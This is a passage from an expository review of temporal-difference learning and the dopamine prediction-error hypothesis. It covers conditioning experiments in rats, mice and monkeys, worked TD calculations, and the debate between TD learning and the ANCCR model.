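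When the value of food falls to zero, V(tone) also falls to zero, without any new tone trials. If events come in chains, the learner follows each chain to its end and discounts for the delay. But it has to repeat this whenever it needs a value, and the number of possible chains can grow very quickly.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise. The learner stores how often it expects each later event to follow the present one, counting distant events less. It also stores what each event is worth. A value is then a single sum:

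**V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)**

M(s, s′) is the discounted number of times event s′ will follow event s, and R(s′) is the current worth of s′. The learner can acquire M by TD learning, treating each occurrence of s′ as the reward. It can then compute a value without following chains of events, but it must store a number for every pair of events.

A three-event sequence brings out the difference. A tone comes on for one step, then a light for one step, and then food worth 1 arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, all three learners give the light a value of 1 and the tone a value of 0.9. Something then changes while the tone is absent:

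| Change | V(tone), TD learning | V(tone), successor representation | V(tone), model-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes worthless | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The light, shown by itself, no longer leads to food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The successor representation adjusts immediately when an outcome changes in value, but not when a later part of the route to it changes. After a change of the second kind, its stored count of food after the tone stays at 0.9 until the tone occurs again. A model-based learner adjusts to both kinds of change as soon as it learns about them. So a program can pass a devaluation test without a map it can search, as long as it stores its predictions of events separately from the values of those events.

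### Why reversal learning is different

In reversal learning, food first follows a tone but not a light, and then the tone and light swap roles. Psychologists often group this with outcome devaluation as a sign of flexibility. Birch and colleagues, for example, list reversal learning among the behavioural signs of a flexible value system.

TD learning can handle reversal learning, but it cannot pass a devaluation test at any learning rate. In reversal learning, the animal experiences the tone without food and the light with food, so TD learning works normally. The light's value overtakes the tone's after seven trials of each with a learning rate of 0.1, and after one trial of each with a learning rate of 1.

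Panayi and Killcross later gave the same rats a reversal task with two levers, only one of which signalled food. After the levers swapped roles, rats pressed the old lever more for the first three days and the new one more over the next three. Damage to the front of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted devaluation but caused no clear problem with reversal, while damage further back disrupted both. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* similarly found that monkeys with early damage to this region kept choosing objects that led to a devalued food but learned reversals normally. Success at reversal is therefore weak evidence of how an animal or a program would cope with devaluation.

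### Sensory preconditioning

Sensory preconditioning uses the two stages of second-order conditioning in the opposite order. First a tone comes before a light, with no food. Then the light comes before food, with no tone. Finally the tone comes on alone, and many animals go to the food cup.

TD learning gives the tone a value of zero throughout. In the first stage no stimulus has any value, so the error when the light follows the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. In the second stage the light's value rises to 1, but the tone is absent, so its value can't change. In second-order conditioning, by contrast, the light already has its value when the tone is first paired with it.

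A model-based learner avoids this difficulty because it learns in the first stage that the tone leads to the light, learns in the second that the light leads to food, and can combine the two at the test. The prediction is less definite for a learner that uses the successor representation. Food has never followed the tone, so the learner's stored count of food after the tone is zero. But if the food arrives while the light is still on, the learner may assign some value to the light itself, and the tone then has value because it predicts the light.

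In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016), 14 rats learned two pairs of sounds, and then the second sound of one pair led to food. At the test, the rats spent more time at the food cup during the first sound of that pair than during the first sound of the other pair, and their dopamine neurons also responded more to it. A general tendency to respond to sounds can't explain the difference, because both first sounds were equally familiar and neither had ever come with food.

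Another possible explanation is that the tone gains value of its own. During the second stage, the light might remind the rat of the tone, so that the rat learns about the absent tone as if it were present. A program that replayed old events during training could do the same. A value acquired this way would be a stored number like any other, so it should remain after the food is devalued.

In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) gave rats 12 trials with each of two pairs of cues, then 36 trials in which the second cue of one pair led to sucrose pellets. The 22 control rats responded more to the first cue of that pair than to the first cue of the other (p = 0.046). In another 21 rats, they silenced the orbitofrontal cortex while the cues were on in the first stage, and these rats showed no difference.

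Hart and colleagues then gave 13 of the control rats pellets and lithium chloride. Some rats became ill straight after the pellets, and the others a day later. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets responded less to the preconditioned cue the first two times it came on (p = 0.02). The groups were small, and responding soon faded in both. Still, a stored value should have kept the rats going to the cup, so the result favours the view that they worked out during the test that the cue led to food they no longer wanted.

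## Dopamine recordings and the temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference learning could match a rat's behaviour well even if the rat's brain didn't use it, so a more direct test is to look for the error in the brain. The main candidate for this error signal is the activity of dopamine neurons, a small population of midbrain cells whose fibres reach the striatum, the frontal cortex and other regions involved in movement and choice.

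Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski developed the idea that dopamine neurons signal the TD error in the mid-1990s. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) is its best-known statement, and combines the theory with Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys. The paper proposes that a dopamine neuron's firing rate is its background rate plus the TD error. A positive error appears as a short burst, a negative error as a pause, and a correct prediction as no change. Dopamine neurons normally fire only about two to eight times a second, so their firing rate can fall much less than it can rise.

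### Three recordings and one equation

In one of Schultz's tasks, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and did not react to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons still fired at the light, but more than a second later, when the juice was due, their firing fell well below the background rate.

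All three recordings follow from the TD error, δ = r(t+1) + γV(t+1) − V(t). Suppose the juice is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the juice arrives six steps after the light. This example uses a complete serial compound, as Schultz and colleagues did, with a separate feature for each step after the light.

When the juice is unexpected, the prediction is zero before and after it. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, which corresponds to a burst of dopamine firing.

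After training, the prediction is 0.59 when the light comes on and climbs to 1 just before the juice. The light raises the prediction from zero, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.59 − 0 = 0.53, a smaller burst. One step later the prediction is 0.66, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.59, or about zero. The error stays there for the rest of the wait because the prediction rises just fast enough to offset the discount. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The burst at the light never disappears because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on.

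If the juice does not come, everything is the same until the last step, when the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the pause in dopamine firing.

Other possible signals would have looked different:

| Possible signal | Unexpected juice | Trained light | Predicted juice | Juice omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Burst | Nothing | Burst | Nothing |
| Predicted value | Nothing | Rise that lasts until the juice is due | Return to background | Return to background |
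| Rescorla-Wagner error | Burst | Nothing | Nothing | Pause |
| TD error | Burst | Short burst | Nothing | Pause |
| Schultz's recordings | Burst | Short burst | Nothing | Pause |

Only the response to the light separates the last two theories. The match is impressive, but the recordings came first and the theory had to fit them. The theory also describes most but not all of the neurons, since each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of them.

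Changing the time of the juice is a harder test. Hollerman and Schultz found that neurons fired again if the juice came half a second early or late, but paused at the usual time only if the juice was late. The serial compound reproduces the late result, but it wrongly produces a pause after early juice. Its features keep running, so at the usual time the model still predicts 1, gets nothing and produces an error of −1. A modeller can fix this by having the juice end the sequence of features, which changes the stimulus representation but not the learning rule.

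The size of the dopamine responses matters too, because many equations would predict a burst and a pause at the right times. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the chance of reward increased towards the end, so that the expected sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The responses of monkey dopamine neurons followed the calculated TD error closely through the sequence.

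### Blocking in single neurons

A stimulus that comes before juice usually also comes before a surprise, but a blocking experiment can separate the juice from the surprise. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz ran one with two monkeys in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (2001). One picture, A, was followed by juice and another, B, was not. The experimenters then added a new picture, X, to A and another, Y, to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y therefore came with juice equally often, but only the juice after Y was a surprise.

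When each new picture appeared alone, the monkeys licked the spout for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X. The same monkeys saw both pictures, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of Kamin's control group, which received fewer shocks than the pretrained rats.

Equal responses to X and Y would have counted against TD learning, because they would have meant that the neurons tracked pairings rather than prediction errors. Of the 85 neurons tested, 39 responded to Y but not X, none to X but not Y, 16 to both and 30 to neither. Thirteen of the 16 that responded to both had also responded to B before it was paired with juice, so Waelti and colleagues suspected that these neurons were reacting to a resemblance between the pictures.

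The responses to the juice also fitted the theory, though less neatly. Early in training with the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons fired after the surprising juice and 9 after the predicted juice. When the experimenters later showed X or Y without juice, 30 of the 85 neurons paused after Y, which now predicted juice, and only one paused after X. These counts show a tendency among neurons that the experimenters had already selected for responding to free juice. They support the Rescorla-Wagner rule equally well.

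### Undoing blocking with a pulse of light

Recordings can't show whether the burst causes learning or only accompanies it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* by adding a burst at the point in a blocking experiment where there is normally none. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an implanted fibre can make them fire.

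Rats first learned that a sound signalled sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing lamp came on with the sound, and the same sugar water followed. In one group, one second of laser pulses excited the dopamine neurons each time the sugar water arrived. A control group received the same pulses but lacked the gene for the light-sensitive protein that allows the laser to excite the neurons. A second control group had the protein but received the pulses between trials.

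Without the pulses, the error is zero, as usual in blocking. If the pulses add an amount *c* to the error, the lamp's associative strength rises by *c* times the learning rate. The hypothesis would have been weakened if the stimulated rats had learned no more about the lamp than the controls, or if pulses between trials had increased learning just as much.

On the first test with the lamp alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port than the rats without the gene (p = 0.005) and those with badly timed pulses (p < 0.001). The difference faded quickly, and the comparison across all three test trials just missed significance (p = 0.055). With 28 rats in three groups, the experiment shows the direction of the effect clearly but leaves its size uncertain. The result has held up well enough that *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*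 uses the same procedure to check that its own stimulation worked.

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel a negative error. They trained 31 rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then withheld the sugar water and stimulated the dopamine neurons when it was due. These rats kept going to the port more than the controls, and still did so the next day without stimulation (p < 0.001 on both days). They responded less than before extinction, perhaps because the stimulation only partly offset the neurons' natural pause.

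The pulses might have acted as an extra reward rather than a false error. The two are equivalent in the TD equation, because adding *c* to the error has exactly the same effect as adding *c* to the reward. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing the pulses with one of two flavours of sugar water, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This counts against an extra reward, but it is also a little hard to explain with TD learning, since a flavour repeatedly paired with a positive error might be expected to gain value.

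### Is the response to a cue an error or a prediction?

Undoing blocking tests the error at the time of the reward, where Rescorla-Wagner and TD learning agree. TD learning differs by also producing an error at a trained cue. The dopamine burst at the cue could be that error, which teaches the animal about whatever came before the cue, or it could be the cue's prediction of reward, which the brain later compares with the reward itself.

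Etienne Maes and colleagues (2020), a different team from the Maes group that struggled to reproduce blocking, found a way to separate these. They gave 16 rats a protein that silences dopamine neurons under laser light. The rats learned that a visual cue signalled food. The experimenters then used the cue in a second-order conditioning test and a blocking test, and silenced the neurons for two and a half seconds around when the cue came on. For comparison trials, they silenced the neurons at some point between trials instead.

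| What silencing removes | Second-order conditioning | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| An error when the cue comes on | Fails, because nothing teaches the animal about the earlier sound | Unaffected, because the cue still predicts the food |
| The cue's prediction of food | Fails, because there is no rise in prediction to learn from | Fails, because the food is a surprise again |

The results matched the TD account's predictions that silencing would prevent learning about the earlier sound and would not cause learning about the added sound in the blocking test. Rats responded less to a sound that came before the silenced cue than to one that came before the cue on comparison trials (z = 1.9, p = 0.03, effect size r = 0.34). They also responded less to both blocked sounds than to a control sound (z = 2.22, p = 0.01, r = 0.39), and silencing did not significantly change their response to the blocked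 sounds (z = 0.05, p = 0.48).

The experiment's logic is stronger than its statistical evidence. These p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test of the main result would give about 0.06. Finding no difference among 16 rats also doesn't rule out a small one. However, a separate group of rats without the earlier blocking test gave the same second-order result, and rats without the silencing protein learned about both sounds. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a review of this kind of experiment, treats the finding as confirmation that the error at a cue can support conditioning by itself.

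### Blocking across an empty gap

In ordinary blocking the old and new stimuli come on together, so an experimenter can't tell which one a neuron is responding to. In *The serial blocking effect*, Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues (2019) used trace conditioning to separate them. Rats saw a light for 30 seconds, waited through a 30-second gap and then received a shock. In a second stage, a clicker filled the gap. Control rats had only the second stage, and two further groups had ordinary blocking with the light and clicker together. Each group had 12 rats, and the experimenters measured how much they froze.

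For the light to block the clicker, the rat must still predict the shock half a minute after the light goes off. A TD model does this if its features last through the gap, but not if it has only an eligibility trace. Normal learning about the clicker would therefore have been evidence against any TD model whose features last that long.

The clicker was blocked, as pretrained rats froze less to it than control rats did (F(1,44) = 22.2). The effect was about as large as with simultaneous stimuli, even though the gap had made the rats less afraid of the light. This suggests that visible fear is a poor guide to how well a stimulus predicts the shock.

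On the first test trial, control rats were more afraid of the light than pretrained rats, even though the pretrained rats had seen the light paired with shock more often. TD learning can explain this, because the clicker was not blocked in the control rats, so it gained more strength and passed some of it back to the light. A second experiment, with 36 rats in the analysis, confirmed that a stimulus filling the gap strengthened fear of the one before it. The absence of this effect would have counted against the idea that one prediction is learned from the next, but a model that does not learn this way can also produce the effect. Rats that feared the second stimulus more in training also feared the first more at the test (r = 0.67). The correlation was weaker when the gap was empty (r = 0.27), but with about 13 rats in each group, the two correlations are not clearly different.

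The results of Mahmud and colleagues support TD learning as an account of behaviour. However, they did not measure dopamine, and they used shock, whereas the classic hypothesis is about reward. Later recordings could use the same design to separate the responses to each cue.

### Does the error move backward?

The classic recordings show the burst at the juice before training and at the light afterwards. TD learning also makes a prediction about what happens in between. With a complete serial compound and no eligibility trace, value moves back one step at a time, and the error should move with it. These are the errors for the six-step example with a learning rate of 0.1:

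| Trials so far | At the light | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | At the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

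As the error travels, it is spread over many time steps and is small at each one. By trial 30, the largest error at any step is 0.18, less than a fifth of the original burst, so the error would be easy to miss in a noisy recording.

Other versions of TD learning predict no wave. With the slowest-fading eligibility trace (λ = 1), the error at the juice changes the values of all the earlier steps at once. The burst then shrinks at the juice and grows at the light, without appearing at the times in between. The same happens if the model treats the whole wait as one situation, because it then has no separate values for those times. A missing wave would rule out some stimulus representations and settings, but not TD learning in general. A clear wave is more informative, because a learner that corrects every prediction at once, only after the outcome, would not produce one.

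For many years nobody saw it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* recorded from dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum of mice learning that smells signalled water. The response to predicted water fell within a single session, while the response to the smell took weeks to grow. According to the paper, simple TD models don't easily explain this, because they predict that the two responses change together. The table shows that they needn't, since after 20 trials the error at the juice has fallen to 0.12 while the error at the light is still only 0.01. But a delay of weeks is much longer than the example suggests, and the mice licked in anticipation well before the response to the smell had developed.

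Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, looked again with a longer delay before the reward. Seven untrained mice smelled an odour for one second and received water two seconds later, while a fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum. In every mouse, the dopamine peak between odour and water moved earlier during training, by about 4 milliseconds a trial on average, or one second in about 250 trials.

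The shift also appeared, and progressed faster, when trained mice learned that a familiar odour now signalled water. The mice also responded immediately to a new odour, probably because it resembled odours they already knew, and this made the shift harder to see. Licking can disturb this kind of recording, but it peaked almost a second after the dopamine did and showed no consistent shift.

The slow sensors may have helped. In simulations by Amo and colleagues, a slow sensor added up the small errors in the wave and made it visible, but it did not create a wave when the learning rule produced none. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine. The shift is good evidence that mice sometimes learn one prediction from the next. *A dopamine mechanism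 for reward maximization* cautiously describes small signals that move backward in some tasks.

### Many errors instead of one

The classic hypothesis has a single error that every dopamine neuron broadcasts. Several newer versions keep the error but let it differ between neurons.

Distributional TD learning keeps many predictions of the same reward. Suppose a tone leads to ten drops of juice half the time and to none the other half. An ordinary TD learner settles on the average, five. A unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles at 7.5, and a unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together the units record how much the reward varies as well as its average. If six drops now arrive, the first unit has a negative error and the second a positive one, so the same reward should produce errors of opposite sign in different neurons. According to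 *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they respond to positive and negative errors, in a way that fits this scheme.

Gershman (2017) also replaces the single prediction with a range, but in his model the range represents the animal's uncertainty about the average. The animal updates this range by the rules of probability after each event. Gershman argues that this explains why dopamine responses are sensitive to sensory preconditioning and latent inhibition, which the classic version can't explain.

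Multi-timescale versions of temporal-difference learning give each unit its own discount factor. A drop of juice ten steps away is worth 0.35 with a factor of 0.9 and 0.90 with a factor of 0.99. A learner with both factors can tell that drop from an immediate reward worth 0.35, but a learner with only the first can't. Dopamine signals in rats broadly fit this idea. They are slowest in the ventral striatum, faster in the dorsomedial striatum and fastest in the dorsolateral striatum, and the slower regions discount future rewards less steeply.

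Work published in 2025 changed the stimulus representation instead. Mice that receive extra, unannounced rewards between trials lick less to a cue, and their dopamine response to it shrinks, much as Rescorla's rats feared a tone less when shocks also came without it. If another cue announces the extra rewards, neither measure falls. TD learning can reproduce this if the representation includes features for the time between trials. The unannounced rewards give that time value, so the cue raises the prediction by less. Recurrent networks trained with TD errors developed similar features on their own.

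This freedom makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a suitable choice of features can make it fit many results that seem to contradict it. Networks that find their own features partly address this problem. In 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* described the basic finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but limited its scope. Error-like signals are clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, and they mostly follow the simple TD model in tasks that a simple TD model can solve.

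### What a match would establish

If the match between dopamine activity and the TD error held, animals and TD programs would share an algorithm as well as an outcome. Two students can both write 391 as the answer to 17 × 23, and only their working shows whether they used the same method. The TD error is part of the working, which a program doesn't need to display to behave correctly. Finding it in a brain, at the right moments and with the right effect on learning, is therefore evidence about which algorithm the brain uses.

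Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to use this error: a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the result to the regions that make the predictions. Researchers have begun to trace these connections. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, from 2025, describes an experiment that paired odours with stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of with water. In an example mouse, one class of striatal neurons developed a lasting response to the odour by the eleventh day, whether or not the stimulation came on that trial. In another mouse, a second class of neurons did not. The first class behaved roughly as a stored prediction should, but single examples can't establish where the brain keeps its values.

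Even if animals share this algorithm, they may also use others. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports dopamine recordings from rats searching a changing maze for rewards. New values spread back step by step along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning. Values also changed in parts of the maze the rats had not just visited, which requires some internal model of how the places connect.

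## Rival accounts of the dopamine signal

In many experiments dopamine neurons fire as the TD error predicts, but a different calculation could produce bursts and pauses at the same moments. The best-developed alternative is adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), which Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested against TD learning in mice in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. ANCCR learns in the opposite direction from TD learning, which predicts food when a tone sounds and corrects the prediction by what happens next. When food arrives, ANCCR searches its memory of earlier events for those that preceded food more often than expected by chance.

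One argument for learning backwards is that searching memory after each meal takes less work than making a prediction from every cue, because an animal encounters many sights and sounds but only occasional food.

### How ANCCR works

Each event leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially, much like an eligibility trace. The learner keeps two running averages of the trace's height. For a tone, M(food) is the average height at the moments when food arrives, and M(all) is the average height at all times. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the updates in this form, where E is the current height of the tone's trace and α and α₀ are learning rates:

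**At each food delivery: M(food) ← M(food) + α[E − M(food)]**

**At every moment: M(all) ← M(all) + α₀[E − M(all)]**

**Retrospective contingency = M(food) − M(all)**

Suppose the tone sounds once a minute, food comes three seconds later, and the trace loses a tenth of its value every second. The trace is at about 0.73 when food arrives and averages about 0.17 overall, so the contingency is the difference, 0.56. For a light that comes on equally often but at random, the trace averages 0.17 both when food arrives and overall, so the contingency is zero. The model links the tone to the food with one decaying number and needs no separate feature for each moment of the wait.

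To decide whether to go to the food cup, the animal still needs a forward prediction. ANCCR gets one from Bayes' rule:

**p(food after tone) = p(tone before food) × p(food) / p(tone)**

If an animal hears 100 tones and gets food after ten of them and at no other time, a tone precedes every food delivery. The backward association, from food to tone, is therefore a perfect 1, while the forward prediction, from tone to food, is a weak 1 × 10/100, or 0.1.

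Finally, the learner takes a weighted average of the backward and forward contingencies and adjusts it for other events that could explain the food. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine signals the result, which marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. Food is marked this way from the start, and the tone is marked once its contingency with food passes a threshold.

In simulations, ANCCR reproduced the classic dopamine responses to cues, expected food and missing food. It also produced blocking, overexpectation and conditioned inhibition, and simulated dopamine stimulation undid blocking. So at least some of the causal experiments that supported TD learning don't count against ANCCR.

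### Eleven tests in mice

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which the two models disagree. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the ventral striatum where support for the TD error had been strongest. These are seven of the tests:

| Test | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice get their first sugar water, at random times | Response starts high and falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in all eight mice |
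| A longer wait since the last drop | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Delay from tone to sugar water goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the tone | Little change | No significant change |
| Tone without sugar water (extinction) | Response to the tone disappears with the licking | Response persists | Persisted after licking stopped |
| A second tone sounds during the wait after the first | Pause | Small burst | Small burst |
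| Training with a gap between tone and sugar water | Burst moves back through the gap | No movement | No movement |
| Two cues precede sugar water, with dopamine neurons silenced from the second cue onwards | No learning about the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is hard to reconcile with TD learning, in which a reward produces its largest error when it is wholly unexpected. The mice licked up the sugar water eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response did not grow because they were gradually discovering that sugar water is good.

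For other results, the TD model's prediction depends on the features it uses. The model predicts a pause at the second tone because that tone restarts its clock, as if the first tone's sugar water had been cancelled. If the model kept a separate clock for each tone, it would predict a burst. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible set of features, and they complain that this freedom makes TD learning unfalsifiable at present.

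The two camps also disagree about the data. Amo and colleagues saw the dopamine peak move backward in time in every mouse they trained with a gap, while Jeong and colleagues saw no such shift. In Jeong's mice, the dopamine response to the tone appeared well before anticipatory licking. In one example, the response appeared on day 4 and the licking on day 12. The mice in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* began licking long before their dopamine response to the smell developed. Neither order fits the simple view that one learned value drives both the dopamine response and the licking.

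### Longer waits, fewer trials

In TD learning, each pairing of tone and food is a chance to learn, so more pairings per hour should mean more learning per hour. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found otherwise. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got sugar water one second after it ended. The groups differed in how long they waited between trials:

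| Wait between trials | Average trials before mice licked to the tone | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits between trials of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, making the wait ten times longer cut the number of trials needed for learning to a tenth, and total training time hardly changed. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, emerging after 36 trials with one-minute waits and 3.6 trials with ten-minute waits. The rule did not hold for one-hour waits, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

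ANCCR predicts this scaling because M(food) changes only when food arrives, whereas the ratio of food to tones in Bayes' rule changes continuously. Both have to cover the same period, or the learner would combine recent associations with an outdated food rate. With food every minute, the learner updates M(food) 60 times an hour. With food every ten minutes, it makes only six updates an hour, so each has to count ten times as much.

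Burke and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute waits still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, so fullness or a night's sleep between sessions is an unlikely cause. Keeping them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help either. Adding unrewarded tones to ten-minute waits didn't impair learning. When mice got chocolate milk during the long waits, they needed 12 trials to learn, closer to the 8.5 expected if only sugar water counted than to the 26.8 expected if all treats did.

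Another experiment separated the time between rewards from the time between tones. The tones came a minute apart, but only half of them led to sugar water. These mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. When only a tenth of the tones led to sugar water, dopamine responses to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards.

In the experiment with 50% reward, Burke and colleagues also compared two parts of the dopamine signal in six mice. The response to the tone emerged after about 25 trials without sugar water, but the dip at the time of the missing sugar water emerged after about 107. TD learning with a serial compound predicts the reverse order. In the six-step juice example, after 20 trials the model predicts 88% of the juice just before it is due, so an omission would produce a large negative error, while the error at the light is only 0.01. With a long eligibility trace, the response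 and the dip should develop together.

Dips are small and hard to detect, which could make them seem late, but this is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the response to the tone had reached 95% of its final size before the dip had reached half of its own. A TD model that learned the timing of the reward after learning the association might fit, but it would no longer predict the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues observed.

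ANCCR fits the licking data better than TD models do, but most of the difference comes from the learning rate. On a standard measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, ANCCR scored 347.2 and the best microstimulus TD model scored 445.5. When Burke and colleagues made a TD model's learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, the model scored 352.7. This change has no basis in TD theory, and the model still needed more total training time with longer waits between rewards.

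### Forgetting without the cue

ANCCR can explain why animals relearn quickly after extinction, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule and simple TD learning do not predict. Tones without food do not change M(food), because it is updated only when food arrives. Extinction instead lowers the estimated rate of food, so the animal stops licking. When food returns, the estimated rate recovers quickly, and so does the licking.

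This account implies that an animal loses the memory only by getting food without the tone. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested this in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), using mice that had learned two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. After the treatments below, the mice heard both tones without sugar water. The experimenters then restored the original arrangement and measured how fast the mice relearned.

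| Treatment | ANCCR prediction for the memory of A | Relearning about A |
|---|---|---|
| A without sugar water | Survives | Within a few trials |
| A without sugar water, mixed with B and sugar water | Lost | As slow as the first time; 7 of 19 mice never relearned |
| The same mixture, with dopamine neurons silenced after the sugar water | Survives | Fast |
| Five days of A without sugar water, then days of B with it | Lost | Slow, though relearning about B was fast |

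The usual explanation of fast relearning is that the animal infers during extinction that its situation has changed and stores a separate memory for the new one, leaving the original intact. If so, the mice in the last row should have relearned quickly, because their first five days matched those of the mice in the first row. The sugar water they received more than two days after they had stopped responding to A should not have mattered. Jeong and colleagues also simulated several such models. Only one reproduced the difference between the first two rows, and it failed to reproduce the effect of silencing dopamine neurons.

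Tone A might instead have become a conditioned inhibitor in the mixed treatment, where it marked the trials without sugar water. That explanation works less well for the last row, since those mice never heard A on the days when B led to sugar water. Slow relearning could also have causes other than "erasure". But ANCCR predicted the whole pattern, including the surprising effect of silencing dopamine neurons on trials without A.

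### Extra rewards with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues' (2025) experiment with unannounced rewards, introduced earlier, also supports TD learning over ANCCR. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, they taught thirty mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Nothing happened on 40% of trials. In the next stage, some mice began to get water without warning on three-quarters of these blank trials. Others got the same extra water, but after a new odour, C.

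Extra water makes odour A less informative, even though water still follows the odour just as often. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. The extra water reduced licking to odour A only when odour C did not precede it. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but by much less when odour C preceded the extra water. The dopamine comparison used eight mice that received the extra water without odour C and five that received it after odour C.

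The difference between the groups is hard to explain with ANCCR. Odour A came before half of the rewards in both groups, so the backward contingency was nearly the same and the model predicted similar drops. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings and found none that matched the results.

TD learning can explain the difference through the value of the wait between trials. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.6 and the wait just before it has a value of 0.1. Ignoring the small discount for one step, the prediction error when the odour appears is 0.5. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait to 0.3, the error falls to 0.3. Announced water raises the value of the wait by less, because odour C comes first and the water arrives later.

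This explanation worked only with some choices of features:

| Features of the TD model | Match with the dopamine results |
|---|---|
| Serial compound that stops when water arrives | No: predicts no change in either group |
| Serial compound that runs through the whole wait | No: predicts a similar drop in both groups |
| One constant feature for the setting | Right pattern, but only with unrealistically steep discounting |
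| Microstimuli | No setting fitted all the results |
| Estimated probability that the next trial is near | Yes |

Qian's recurrent networks, which had at most 50 units and received only the odours and the water as input, reproduced the results and learned similar features. This strengthens the case for the last row, which would be weak if it rested only on choosing that row after seeing the others fail.

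In 2026, Jeong and colleagues replied that the experiment overlooked generalisation between cues. If mice treat odours A and C as partly the same, every reward still follows an odour of that general kind when the water is announced, which protects the response to A. Unannounced water weakens both the specific and the general association. As evidence, they noted that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually quickly, and that their own mice were slower to stop responding to tone A when B still led to sugar water. They also found that a recurrent network like Qian's did not reproduce the slow relearning in their mixed treatment.

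The reply is plausible, but it adds to ANCCR an assumption about how mice represent cues, the kind of freedom that Jeong and colleagues had objected to in TD models. It could be tested by signalling the extra water with a cue very unlike odour A, such as a light, which should weaken generalisation and make the response to A fall further.

In a related experiment, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) reported results that fit ANCCR, but Qian and colleagues showed that their TD models could reproduce them too, so the results do not distinguish between the two theories. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published alongside Qian's paper, interpreted that paper's findings as reaffirming the TD account.

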